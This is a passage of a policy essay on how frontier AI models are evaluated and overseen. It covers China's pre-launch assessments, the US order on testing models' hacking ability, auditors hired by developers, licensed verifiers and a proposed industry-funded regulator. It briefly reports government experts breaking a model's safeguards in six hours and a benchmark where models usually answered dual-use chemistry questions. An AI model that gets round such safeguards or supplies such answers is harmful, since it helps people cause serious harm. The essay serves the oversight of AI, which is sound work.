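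Until then, an evaluator without legal powers depends on companies inviting it in, as METR did at OpenAI. A government is in a somewhat better position than METR, but only while legislation looks likely, because a company that refuses to cooperate may then bring on the legislation it hoped to avoid.

### What China tests for

China already requires a security assessment before launch for public generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. The requirement comes from its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Providers must also file their services' details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024. The measures exempt models that an organisation develops or uses but doesn't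 offer to the mainland public, so they wouldn't cover the kind of internal use that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

A 2024 technical standard for the assessment, since replaced by a national one, listed 31 risks under five headings: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and inaccuracy in services that need to be reliable. The developer, or an assessor it hired, had to put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it was supposed to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a separate set of permissible ones. Some of the permissible questions were about China's political system and history, so a developer couldn't pass by making its model avoid every sensitive subject. Officials also tried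 the service themselves before accepting the filing.

The regime shows that a state can assess hundreds of AI services before launch. But a model could pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, which would be too lenient for a model that might help someone make a weapon. The standard set no comparable score for hacking or biological capability. Its purpose was to control what chatbots tell the public, and any government that can block a model may be tempted to use that power in the same way. A law creating an evaluator with compulsory powers should therefore list the harms the evaluator may test for and exclude political opinions.

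### The American order of June 2026

For a few weeks in spring 2026, the American centre, then called CAISI, seemed to be gaining influence. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had prioritised rapid innovation. Including OpenAI and Anthropic, five companies had now agreed to testing.

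Meanwhile, the White House was drafting an executive order that relied on other agencies. CyberScoop reported that the draft allowed 90 days for tests of new models by agencies including the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications. It also reported that Trump postponed the order hours before the signing was due to be announced. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites media reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his job as White House AI adviser in March, played a major part in the delay. Sacks dropped his opposition once the testing period was cut to 30 days.

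Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking ability and to set a threshold. The NSA's director then decides which models exceed the threshold and are therefore "covered frontier models". Developers may ask the government whether a model they are working on qualifies, and may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". They may also work with the government to choose those partners, which are meant to help protect critical infrastructure.

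The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has only a consultative role in designing this system, and the order doesn't list it among those the NSA's director should consult about individual models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, some officials complained that a new group was getting work CAISI already did.

The NSA is a reasonable choice for testing AI systems' hacking ability because it has some of the world's best hackers and knows what foreign ones are doing. Its partners, CISA and the Treasury, are less well equipped. According to the Brennan Center, the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, while the Treasury knows about threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead a government-wide response to AI. The NSA also lost leaders in 2025 in what the Brennan Center calls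 a politically motivated purge.

### Which models the order covers

The order leaves the threshold to classified work, so nobody outside the process can say exactly which models qualify. Under the order's text, a model qualifies only through its hacking ability, so one that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not be covered. The access period also depends on a planned release, so the order would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

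Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could give the government three days and still comply with the order. Three days is too short even for the reduced evaluation described earlier. But the period comes before the release to trusted partners, which may itself come weeks before the public launch, so there could be time to fix a serious problem if the testers found one.

Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or any other requirement to get permission before releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service points out that this arrangement leaves gaps if major developers decline, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used separate export-control powers to make Anthropic withdraw two models, so a developer deciding whether to participate had reason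 to consider the government's other powers as well as the order's wording.

The Federation of American Scientists has a different objection, that the NSA's director has authority over both the standard and the decision on whether a model meets it. If the tests are badly designed, no expert outside the process could notice. Mistakes are likely in a new field, as the accidents in AISI's and the developers' cyber tests showed.

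### From June to November

On 9 June *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's summary, one of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director and Trump's chief adviser on cybersecurity. The centre could still test models and share results within government. A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* that carrying out the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort".

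The White House announced on 3 August that the testing framework was complete. Stanciuc quotes an official as saying that it had met its deadline and that talks on next steps were under way. But Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the administration had not released the document or the measurements it would use, or said when companies would start. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the administration later declined, in a letter from Cairncross's office, to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

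The centre became CAISSI in September. In October Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the three senior officials who were to move to the White House would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The report also quoted a senior Commerce Department official as saying that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited the two men to co-manage the centre six months earlier. If so, the White House was involved in running the centre before the executive order.

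On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. The head of NIST was serving as the centre's acting director. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre but pointed to the president's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science council.

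Critics told the Associated Press that the centre's findings could be altered or toned down to suit the technology industry. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing if it did, since they can't see the reports, the framework or the threshold.

### The case for secrecy and central control

The administration does have reasons for secrecy. According to Gizmodo, the instruction to CAISI came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Attackers could also use a table ranking models by hacking ability to choose one. Publishing the test questions would let developers train their models on them, and questions based on intelligence could reveal how the government gathered it. Companies may also be more open with a tester that doesn't publish what it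 learns.

These are good reasons to withhold attack methods, test questions and unrepaired flaws. They are weaker reasons to withhold general conclusions, and weaker still to withhold the framework's rules. AISI told the public that its experts had broken GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours without teaching anyone how to do it. The American centre's 2024 reports described what models could do in biology and hacking, and the administration has not identified any harm from those reports. A pause of a few weeks while officials worked out what to classify would have been easy to defend, but by November the pause had lasted five months.

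There is also a practical argument for moving the centre closer to the president. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. Others told the Associated Press that it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They may be right, because an evaluator is of little use if its warnings don't reach someone who can act on them, and even excellent work by a few dozen people inside a standards agency can go unread by anyone with power.

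Cairncross would hold several roles that are better kept separate. He helped stop the centre's public reports, his office refused to release the framework, the NSA must consult him about which models are covered, and he would now supervise some of the testers. He may do all of this well, but if he thought releasing a model was important to the country, the people best placed to object would be working for him. A government that wants its evaluator close to the president could have the testers report to someone without these other roles and guarantee them the right to brief the White House directly.

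### *Trump v. Slaughter* and the independent agency

Americans who want a federal evaluator free of presidential control have usually imagined an independent agency. Until 2026, Congress could create a commission whose members the president could dismiss only for a specific cause, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935, and dozens of agencies used it.

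The Supreme Court largely ended it on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing either of misconduct, and Slaughter sued. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove anyone who exercises it on his behalf. The FTC makes binding rules, investigates companies, imposes penalties and sues in the government's name, all of which the Court said was well within executive power.

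The ruling changes little for CAISSI, which was never independent. The administration had dismissed its director in April, when *Humphrey's Executor* was still the law. But the ruling removes the most obvious way to make CAISSI independent. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House, and that an AI regulator would too. He therefore wants a private body to set standards and auditors to check them. His claim about agencies goes a little further than the ruling, because the Court declined to define the limits of executive power, but it is a safe assumption about any agency that could order a company to delay a model.

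An evaluator without such powers might still qualify for protection. The Court left in place the idea that an agency need not be under the president's control if it "exercises no part of the executive power". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. A body that tested models only by invitation and published advice could fairly argue that it exercises no executive power. Such a body would be close to the advisory commission Calo proposed in 2014.

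Compulsory access would weaken the argument, since an official who makes a company hand over a model is carrying out a mandate against a private party. Congress may therefore have to choose between an evaluator that developers can't refuse and one whose leaders the president can't fire. Even the second option is uncertain. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) records that the dissenting justices thought the ruling put the Chemical Safety Board's leaders at risk of being fired, although the board only investigates accidents and makes recommendations and does not regulate or fine anyone. They also named the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose resident inspectors are one of the models for embedded assessment.

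The Federal Reserve won't be much help as a precedent, because an AI evaluator founded in the 2020s has no long tradition of political independence. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by five votes to four, the Court let a Fed governor stay in office while her case continued. DLA Piper stresses that the ruling was interim and that the majority relied on the country's long tradition of protecting central banking from political interference.

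The majority also argued that when the president is responsible for officials, voters know whom to blame if they fail. It said that officials who don't answer to the president don't become neutral experts as a result, and often just become more obedient to Congress. This is a serious argument for putting an evaluator under elected control, but it assumes that voters can find out how the evaluator performed. They can't if its results, its criteria and the list of models it examined are all secret. The public therefore needs to see more of the evaluator's work when the president has more power over it.

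### What legislation could still protect

In March 2025, before most of these events, Brookings argued for a permanent technical agency created by statute. Its well-paid, nonpartisan experts would test the latest models for specific national-security and public-safety risks, and companies would take part voluntarily. Brookings thought only a government agency could bring all the relevant companies and researchers together to agree on which risks to measure and how. It also pointed to NIST, which since 2017 has tested facial-recognition algorithms that companies submit and ranked them by how accurately they identify people of different ages, sexes and races, so that buyers can compare products.

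That example supports the claim that civil servants can test AI well and publish results that companies accept. But facial recognition is an easier case, because each algorithm does one job, the right answers are known, and a published error rate doesn't help anyone commit a crime. A company also has a commercial reason to submit a good algorithm, while a developer may gain little from an official report that its model is excellent at hacking.

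A statute would still be useful after *Slaughter*, though it probably couldn't protect the head of an agency with enforcement powers from being removed by the president. It could define what the agency tests for and fund the agency for several years. It could also require the agency to publish a summary of every evaluation by a fixed date and give the full version to certain members of Congress. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedural rules for agencies. A president could still replace a director who insisted on publishing, but the replacement would have the same legal duty.

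Other protections have bigger drawbacks. Congress could require Senate approval of the director, but a long dispute over a nominee would leave the agency without a leader, which is already the case at CAISSI. It could put a commission in charge and require votes from both parties before the agency acted, but that might make the agency too slow for a 30-day test. *Slaughter* left open whether Congress can protect officials below the top level, and it may have weakened the job security of ordinary civil servants. Congress could instead put the evaluator in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws, so this body could test and report but not issue orders to companies.

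The Federation of American Scientists proposes a remedy that would not need a new agency. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, as third-party assessors under Executive Order 14409. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision, but someone outside the NSA would check the evidence. The extra step would take time, and the assessors would not be fully independent. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department that set the standard would also choose the people who check it.

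## Using contracted, licensed or industry-run evaluators

Universities and non-profits run the federally funded research centres under contract to the government, so their testers aren't civil servants. Alternatively, the developer can hire an auditor itself, the state can license several evaluators and let developers choose among them, or the industry can pay for a single body that a public regulator supervises. METR could work under any of these arrangements with the same staff and tests, but it would have to please different people in each.

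| | Government contractor | Company-hired auditor | Licensed verifier | Industry-funded regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who hires it | A government agency | The developer | The developer, from a list the state approves | The industry as a whole, through fees |
| Who sets the standard | The agency | The developer, unless a law or code does | The state sets required outcomes; the verifier picks its methods | The body, with its public supervisor's approval |
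| Who sees the result | The agency, which decides what to publish | The developer's managers and board | The developer and the licensing authority | The body, the developer and the public supervisor |
| Who can dismiss it | The agency | The developer | The developer can switch; the state can revoke the licence | The public supervisor or the legislature |

### Contracts with the government

In its proposal for Executive Order 14409, the Federation of American Scientists also names centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, which already do AI and cybersecurity work for the agencies involved. It compares the plan to FedRAMP, the US programme for approving cloud services for government use. Under FedRAMP, an outside assessor tests the service and officials decide whether to authorise it. The cloud company normally hires that assessor, whereas the Defense Department would choose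 the AI assessors. The AI assessors would therefore depend less on developers and more on the department.

A contractor evaluates what its contract covers. If the department asked a research centre to check hacking tests, the centre would have no reason to look at biological risks. If it found the tests badly designed, the NSA could disregard the finding without the public learning of it. The contract could give the centre a right to report disagreements to Congress. Without that right, the centre could catch honest mistakes but couldn't do much if the NSA chose to ignore them.

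The EU AI Office also buys expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance, split into six lots. Five lots each covered one type of risk, which contractors would model and build tests for: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over models; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and wider risks to society. The sixth was for software to run evaluations of AI agents. The office keeps its legal powers and makes the final judgement.

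Contracting out evaluations suits an office that struggles to fill senior posts, because a contractor can pay its researchers more than the EU does. But the office loses the knowledge when the contract ends unless it owns the tests and employs people who can run them. It also still needs a few experts of its own to write the tender and recognise poor work.

In the United States, CAISSI has worked with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the first product, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Experts chose the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. The models typically got half the questions right, and the best got about two-thirds. Even when a model recognised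 that a question might be dangerous, it usually answered. The researchers had expected refusals to become more common as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such pattern.

The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that officials should interpret the results and make any policy decisions. Scale has kept the questions private so that developers can't train models on them. The test usefully measures the quality of models' answers, but it would take an uplift trial to show that a novice could carry them out in a laboratory.

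The government and Scale developed DualChem under a cooperative research agreement signed in February 2025. Under this form of contract, a US agency may contribute staff and facilities but not money, so the government didn't strictly buy the benchmark. It came out 20 months after the signing, a long time in this field, though the partners may have spent only part of that time on it. Scale also has ties to the industry, since Meta bought a 49 per cent stake in it in June 2025. An agency that wants independence from developers therefore has to check who owns its contractors as well as who pays them.

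One advantage of the partnership, probably unintended, is that a contractor with a contractual right to publish may be harder to silence than an office inside a department. In October Scale could tell the public how models had done on a test built with the centre, although CAISSI had published none of its own model assessments since June.

### Auditors that developers hire

Developers arrange most outside testing themselves, and their policies give them wide discretion over it. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic and Google DeepMind as promising external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI as promising it "when available and feasible". The EU tried to make the practice more regular with a code published in 2025, and politicians in Washington and Illinois tried other approaches in 2026.

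The American attempt is a two-page accord. President Trump signed it at the White House on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) notes that Microsoft, which is developing its own models and has stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, did not sign.

The accord described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) has four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports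 from everyone involved and sees that the company acts on them.

The accord usefully covers training as well as deployment, so an auditor could look at a research model the company never meant to sell, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. It also lets the auditor go to the board without going through the managers who want to launch. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. Still, a joint promise by six of them makes it harder for one to drop its auditor quietly.

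The audit standard is weak because the company decides what its controls are intended to do. The auditor has to determine whether the controls "are operating as intended", in the wording reproduced by Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). OpenAI deliberately turned off its cyber filters for the July hacking tests, so an auditor who considered only this question could have reported that the filters were working as intended. It would be better to ask whether the controls are adequate for the risk, which requires a standard set outside the company.

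The accord has no penalties either. Trump called it "morally binding". Each company picks its own auditor, although Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". None of the four layers requires anyone to publish the auditor's findings or send them to the government. The signatories left room for later laws, but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the accord a stopgap in place of federal legislation that Trump still opposes.

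#### The December deadlines

The accord gave no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the president's Super Intelligence Force, a task force of officials. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has no statutory authority. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance by that same January date.

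Companies will hire their auditors up to a month before they have standards to audit against, which is an odd order. The board committees are also unlikely to have an audit when they first meet, since Brundage and colleagues expect even their lightest audit to take weeks to a few months. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

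The White House has also not announced who counts as independent, what access an auditor must have, or what happens if a company misses a deadline. An auditor who only sends a questionnaire and conducts three interviews would apparently satisfy the commitment as well as one who works on site. Six companies have four weeks to hire auditors, and few organisations could do the work well. METR, one of those few, already assesses four of the six companies. If METR and the few others like it are busy, the quickest solution will be to hire a large consultancy that knows how to audit a company but not how to test a frontier model.

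An auditor could easily improve on these terms before signing by asking for the access that Charnock and colleagues recommend and for a right to publish. They report that the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has set out minimum conditions for credible embedded assessments. If the leading evaluators all refused to work without these conditions, developers would have to accept them or explain why they had hired someone else.

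#### Illinois and the EU

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit whether they comply with the law's requirements on safety frameworks. In these frameworks, developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and they must describe how they use third parties to assess those risks and their defences against them.

Here, too, the company sets much of the standard, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass every year. The law requires an outside auditor for compliance, but the provisions that Charnock and colleagues quote leave the developer to describe its own approach to outside testing of models. The audit also happens yearly rather than before each deployment, so a company that releases four models a year could launch three between audits. SB 315 still improves on the accord in one respect, because a developer in Illinois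 that dismisses its auditor must by law find another, whereas the accord is only a promise.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring outside tests of the model itself. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test any model that poses systemic risk. There are two main exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluator if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and failed to appoint one. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment.

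The exception for a failed search is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives a developer that dislikes outside testing a reason to offer terms no good evaluator will accept. The Commission can limit this by asking to see the offer. A developer can also decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, and show compliance another way. Unlike the accord, however, the Code is backed by the Commission's power to evaluate the model itself if it doubts the result.

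### Licensed evaluators in competition

Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, proposed a market for regulation in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). They argued that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that write their own have no democratic mandate. Under their proposal, the government would decide what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators that can achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators and follow its rules.

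The private regulators would compete for customers. One might rely on testing and another on continuous monitoring of a company's systems, and whichever achieved the required outcome at lower cost would win business. The government would check the regulators' results and revoke the licences of those that failed. In principle, this gives the public the benefits of competition without letting companies choose their own level of safety. A regulator could also work in several countries under licences from each, so developers would not face different tests in every market.

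Competition could instead reward leniency, because a developer has reason to prefer the evaluator least likely to delay its launch. Clark and Hadfield rely on the government to notice lenient evaluators. That is feasible where harms are frequent enough to count, as with car accidents, but much harder for frontier models.

Suppose two licensed verifiers each approve 12 models a year, and 1 per cent of the models approved by the careful one go on to cause a serious incident, compared with 4 per cent for the lax one. The lax verifier has a 61 per cent chance (0.96^12) of getting through its first year without an incident, compared with 89 per cent for the careful one. Over five years the chances fall to 9 and 55 per cent. A government that judged verifiers by results would often need years to tell them apart, and by then both would be testing very different models from the ones they started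 with. If catastrophes are far rarer, as everyone hopes, the government might never see enough of them to tell the verifiers apart.

The government would therefore have to inspect how verifiers work, for example by repeating some of their evaluations or by giving them models with hidden faults to find. Both require the government to employ machine-learning researchers. With licensing, a government can employ fewer experts, but it still needs some of the best ones.

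#### California's lighter version

California has considered registration, which demands less of evaluators than licensing does. Assembly Bill 1405, as drafted in 2025 by its sponsor, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would make AI auditors register with the state's Government Operations Agency before carrying out audits required by state law. They would pay a fee and supply information about themselves for the agency to publish. The public could report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency could pass the reports to other state bodies.

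A public register would help developers find auditors and help everyone else find out who they are. It would also make it harder for an auditor with a bad record to start again with new customers. But being listed would not show that an auditor can elicit a model's capabilities or break a safeguard, and a firm might advertise its listing as if it did. The bill governs auditors where another law already requires an audit, and would not itself require one.

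A second Californian bill, SB 813, was closer to Clark and Hadfield's idea. In Senator Jerry McNerney's original 2025 version, the attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI systems. Certification would be voluntary, and developers that had it could use it as a defence if sued over injury or property damage. This resembles Scherer's 2016 plan, but with private certifiers instead of a public agency.

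The legal defence gives developers a reason to take part without compelling them, and it addresses their complaint that an audit creates evidence for their opponents in court. But if a lax verifier approves a dangerous model, people harmed by the model may find it harder to recover damages than if nobody had checked it. A state that offers such a defence should withhold it when the developer concealed information or changed the model after the test.

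### An industry-funded regulator

A private non-profit, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), already regulates American stockbrokers. It writes rules for brokerage firms, inspects them and can fine or expel them, and the firms pay for it. Its power comes from federal law, which requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and can remove its directors for misconduct.

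On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body of this kind. A board of independent technical experts would oversee it, AI companies would fund its staff and computing, and the federal government would supervise it. The body would develop tests with government agencies and the national laboratories. Nguyen and colleagues explain that developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of deploying a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

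The plan appeals to companies. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report, records praise from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The government had just used export controls against Anthropic and persuaded OpenAI to change a release, and both companies thought it had overreacted. A permanent body with a known timetable would be more predictable. It could also pay researchers close to what developers pay, which no government evaluator can. But the plan's appeal to companies should make outsiders cautious, since companies may like a regulator because they expect to influence it.

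#### Whom it would answer to

Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. It would let Wall Street as well as Silicon Valley help set safety standards, because banks worry about AI-assisted hacking. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was considering the proposal, and Trump had not yet seen it.

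Accounts differ on what sort of body the plan would create. Bloomberg's sources described an independent regulatory agency that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does, although FINRA isn't a government agency. Bloomberg also reported that the SEC's role, the funding and the kinds of test were unclear. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation, which would normally mean a private body. Hassabis's plan, as Bloomberg summarised it, mentions federal oversight without specifying the SEC.

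After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss the leaders of an agency with power over companies. He couldn't directly dismiss the leaders of a private body, but he could replace the officials who supervise it. The SEC is also an unlikely supervisor, because it protects investors and oversees markets, and its staff have no particular knowledge of how to test a model for biological risk. It would have to trust the private body's technical judgement or borrow experts from somewhere like CAISI.

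The draft order circulated within the administration and then stalled. The September accord adopted the idea of self-regulation but did not create the organisation. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the task force will now deal with them through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The forum can help companies share methods, but it has no power to inspect or punish them, and no public regulator approves its decisions.

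#### What an order could not do

Even a signed order would probably not have produced an AI version of FINRA. An order can tell agencies to cooperate with a private body, but FINRA has power over brokers because Congress made membership compulsory. Hassabis's second stage, in which a company can't deploy a model without going through the body, would need a similar law.

Courts also limit the power a private body can exercise on its own. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled, at a preliminary stage, that FINRA could not expel the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI body that blocked a release would face the same objection, so a government official would probably need to confirm the decision. That would add a step to a 30-day process, and the supervising agency would have to review decisions rather than approve them automatically.

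Nguyen and colleagues accept the FINRA model as a reasonable starting point but point out ways AI differs from stockbroking. Testing a frontier model, unlike inspecting a stockbroker, could easily produce national-security secrets. They want the body to sort its findings from the start into unclassified ratings, confidential reports to developers and classified details, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set limits. They also doubt that allied governments would accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards, and suggest reserving seats for allies and public-interest groups.

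Their most useful suggestion for the voluntary stage is to tie each company's funding to a promise of access over several years, including access to models it uses only internally. A developer that wanted to shut the evaluators out before an awkward release would then have to publicly abandon the whole agreement.

### Comparing the five options

The table compares these arrangements with a government evaluator such as AISI. The entries are judgements about how each would probably work, because only government evaluators and company-hired auditors have much of a track record with frontier models.

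| | Government evaluator | Government contractor | Company-hired auditor | Licensed verifier | Industry-funded regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Varies widely | Strong in chosen fields | Strong, but scarce | Unproven | Potentially strong |
| Speed | Fast once staffed | Slow to hire, then fast | Fast | Slow to establish, then fast | Slow to establish, then fast |
| Access to secrets | Best for state secrets | Both kinds, through the agency | Company secrets only | Mainly company secrets | Company secrets; some state secrets |
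| Legal force | None to strong | The agency's own | Weak unless law requires the audit | Strong if law requires approval | Strong if law requires membership |
| Resistance to industry pressure | Fairly high | Fairly high | Low | Low to medium | Low to medium |
| Resistance to political pressure | Low | Low to medium | High | Medium | Medium |

**Expertise.** The gap between AISI and CAISI shows how much a government evaluator's expertise depends on its budget and pay rules. Contractors aren't bound by government pay rules, and research centres already have good people in fields such as cybersecurity, though fewer who have trained frontier models. Auditors such as METR pay well, but there are few of them. An industry-funded regulator could afford to hire the most people. The quality of licensed verifiers would depend on how strictly the state examined them.

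**Speed.** A company can hire an auditor in days if it already has a contract to copy. A government has to put the contract out to tender, and it would need a law before it could license evaluators or make membership of a regulator compulsory. Once these steps are done, any of the five options could work within a 30-day window.

Evaluators need secret information from both intelligence agencies and AI developers. Intelligence agencies will share most readily with other parts of government and with contractors whose staff have clearance. Developers may be more open with an auditor they chose, as Anthropic was with METR, but they can also limit what that auditor sees. A licensed verifier or industry-funded regulator would get whatever access the law required. The body Hassabis proposes could learn about threats from the agencies it worked with.

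**Legal force.** The EU AI Office can fine a company that refuses access, while AISI and CAISI can't. A contractor has only the authority its agency delegates to it. An auditor under the White House accord can rely only on its contract, while one in Illinois can rely on a law that requires the audit. A state could give a licensed verifier more power by forbidding companies to release a system without its approval, and Congress could likewise forbid a regulator's members to release one without the regulator's approval.

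A company has leverage over an auditor it hired, because it can replace the auditor, and over licensed verifiers, because it can switch between them. An industry-funded regulator is harder for one company to replace, but large developers acting together could influence its budget and standards. Governments and their contractors don't need developers' money, but they may need developers' consent to access their systems, and a contractor may hope to sell to developers later.

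**Pressure from politicians.** The Trump administration could remove CAISI's head and stop its reports, but it had no comparable power over METR. Contractors are less exposed than CAISI but more exposed than METR, because an agency can let a contract lapse but can't dismiss the researchers. A hostile official could also revoke a verifier's licence or refuse to approve a regulator's rules. Having several verifiers gives some protection, since it is harder to pressure them all.

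### Combining them

The table's last two rows show that evaluators tend to be independent of either politicians or developers, but not both. A single body can reduce one kind of pressure or the other, but two bodies that depend on different parties can check each other. If AISI and METR tested the same model and only one reported a serious problem, outsiders would know to ask why. However, the developer would have to host two teams of evaluators and protect its secrets from both.

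The EU already has such a combination. The developer hires an external evaluator under the Code of Practice, and the AI Office can evaluate the model again with its own staff or outside experts it appoints. The developer therefore has a reason to choose an evaluator whose findings will hold up if the AI Office checks them. The Federation of American Scientists' plan combines contracted assessors with a decision by officials, and Gadinis would have a private body write the standards that private auditors apply.

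Nguyen and colleagues divide the work more finely. Their plan is meant to keep industry money out of safety definitions, so companies would instead pay for shared testing software, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that already runs AI benchmarks. Institutions with a public-interest record would do the evaluations. For example, RAND, a research organisation experienced in classified work, could work with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which specialises in civil rights. But three sets of institutions would have to agree before a launch, and the plan doesn't specify who decides if they disagree.

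A simpler option for a country that already has a small government evaluator is to have private evaluators examine every frontier model and the government repeat a random quarter of the evaluations. Suppose the two verifiers in the earlier example do 12 evaluations a year each, and one missed serious problems in four of its 12. If officials repeated three of those 12, they would have about a 75 per cent chance of picking at least one of the four. Repeating six evaluations a year across both verifiers would take about 16 full-time staff, if each evaluation took 20 people six weeks. CAISSI already has enough people to do this, but it would need the right to see the same models and records as the private evaluators.

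## Paying and overseeing evaluators so that they stay independent

Repeating a sample of evaluations would expose some lenient evaluators, but giving evaluators less reason to be lenient would help more. Under the White House accord, six companies are choosing and paying their own auditors, whom they have until 31 December to hire. An auditor that wants next year's contract has to consider how the company will react to bad news. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues warned that this arrangement had caused recurring problems in other industries, and they wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of the year.

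### What a lenient report is worth

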